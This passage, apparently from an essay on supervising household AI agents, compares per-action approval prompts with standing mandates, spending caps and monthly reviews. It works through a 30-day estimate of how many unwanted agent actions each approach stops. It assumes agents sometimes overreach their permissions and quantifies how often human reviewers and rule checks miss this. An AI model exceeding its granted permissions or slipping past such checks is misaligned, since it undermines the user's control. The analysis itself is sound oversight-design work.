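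Vendors have an incentive to call changes immaterial. *Delegation Rights* leans towards having independent auditors judge agents under public oversight, since websites may favor their own assistants and a government agency may update its standards too slowly. It proposes updating the standards through periodic reviews and after events such as a new vulnerability or a large failure. A person's mandate could likewise come up for renewal on regular dates, to catch slow drift, and after sudden changes.

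### What should a monthly summary ask?

CTRL's notices about data sharing led nobody to change a setting, whereas 43 people changed their answers after Mackenzie's Mission warned that the answers would soon be final. The two messages differed in other ways, but only the second attached a consequence to doing nothing. A monthly summary of an agent's activity would probably also need such a consequence to get people to act.

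The renewal request could list each permission with what the agent did under it, according to the records of the bank and the email provider, and offer three answers: keep it, narrow it or end it. The British rule suggests that if the man doesn't reply within two weeks, the agent should lose the permissions that could do the most damage, such as writing to new people and spending more than a few dollars, and keep the harmless ones. He would notice when something stopped working, which is inconvenient but harder to ignore than an email.

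The weakness is that penalizing silence at renewal encourages people to quickly choose "keep all". Open banking customers can reconfirm several accounts with one answer, and a similar button would be convenient here. Without it, the user would have to look at each permission, but might abandon the agent, as some people abandoned their budgeting apps. A reasonable compromise is to ask about three or four important permissions one by one and group the rest, though nobody has compared the alternatives.

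### A month of approvals, worked through

Suppose that the man approves each of the agent's actions that can change something, and consider 30 days of this. Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| | Result for 30 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,200 | Assumes 40 a day |
| Time spent answering | 100 minutes | Assumes 5 seconds each |
| Unwanted actions among them | 6 | Assumes 1 in 200 |
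| Unwanted actions he stops, if he catches 13.6% | About 0.8 | Overall rate for the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study |
| Unwanted actions he stops, if he catches 5% | About 0.3 | Approximate rate for those testers after 50 or more prompts |

He would give up 100 minutes and let through more than five of the six unwanted actions. Even at the higher rate, in about four months out of ten he would stop none of them.

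Now suppose he replaces the prompts with a mandate. The agent may never permanently delete anything or write to anyone about the estate. It may spend up to $300 a month, and he reviews a summary once a month. Assume that this takes him 20 minutes in all, that two of the six unwanted actions break a "never" rule, and that another would exceed the cap. If the software misses 14% of forbidden actions, as Yan's prototype did with tools, the rules stop about 1.7 of the two. With the cap, the mandate stops about 2.7 actions, compared with 0.8 or 0.3 for the prompts. The other 3.3 go ahead, and he learns of them at the review, on average about two weeks late.

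The 2.7 depends on the assumption that three of the six fall under his limits, so it has little value by itself. The break-even point is more informative. Leaving the cap aside, rules that work 86% of the time match a person who catches 13.6% of unwanted actions once they cover about 16% of those actions. To match a person who catches 5%, they need to cover only 6%. The guess that 1 action in 200 is unwanted does not change the break-even point, because it affects both sides equally.

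The comparison reverses if he reviews as well as the people in Yan's experiment, who refused about 60% of overreach when they judged every action. His rules would then have to cover about 70% of the unwanted actions, more than four of the six, which two "never" rules are unlikely to do. But someone who answers 40 prompts a day while making dinner is probably more like Anthropic's testers, who also had programming to do.

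The mandate has drawbacks that the calculations leave out. The rule about the estate would also stop the agent from telling the lawyer that he has changed his phone number, and the cap could block an order he wanted. He also gives up the chance to notice something odd that no rule covers. He could keep that chance for the few actions for which *Delegation Rights* would always require separate confirmation, which might come to two or three prompts a week.

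The time per decision is the best supported of the rates in this example. Yan's participants took about eight seconds for each action, which would raise the monthly total from 100 minutes to nearly 160. Nobody appears to have measured the others for household agents: how many actions a day need approval, what share of them the person doesn't want, how many of those a tired person catches in the fourth week, or what share would fall under the rules that people actually write. Nobody has measured how much a monthly review catches either. A vendor could find that out fairly easily by adding a few harmless false entries, such as a purchase that never took place, to the summaries of volunteers who agree to it, and counting how many volunteers object.
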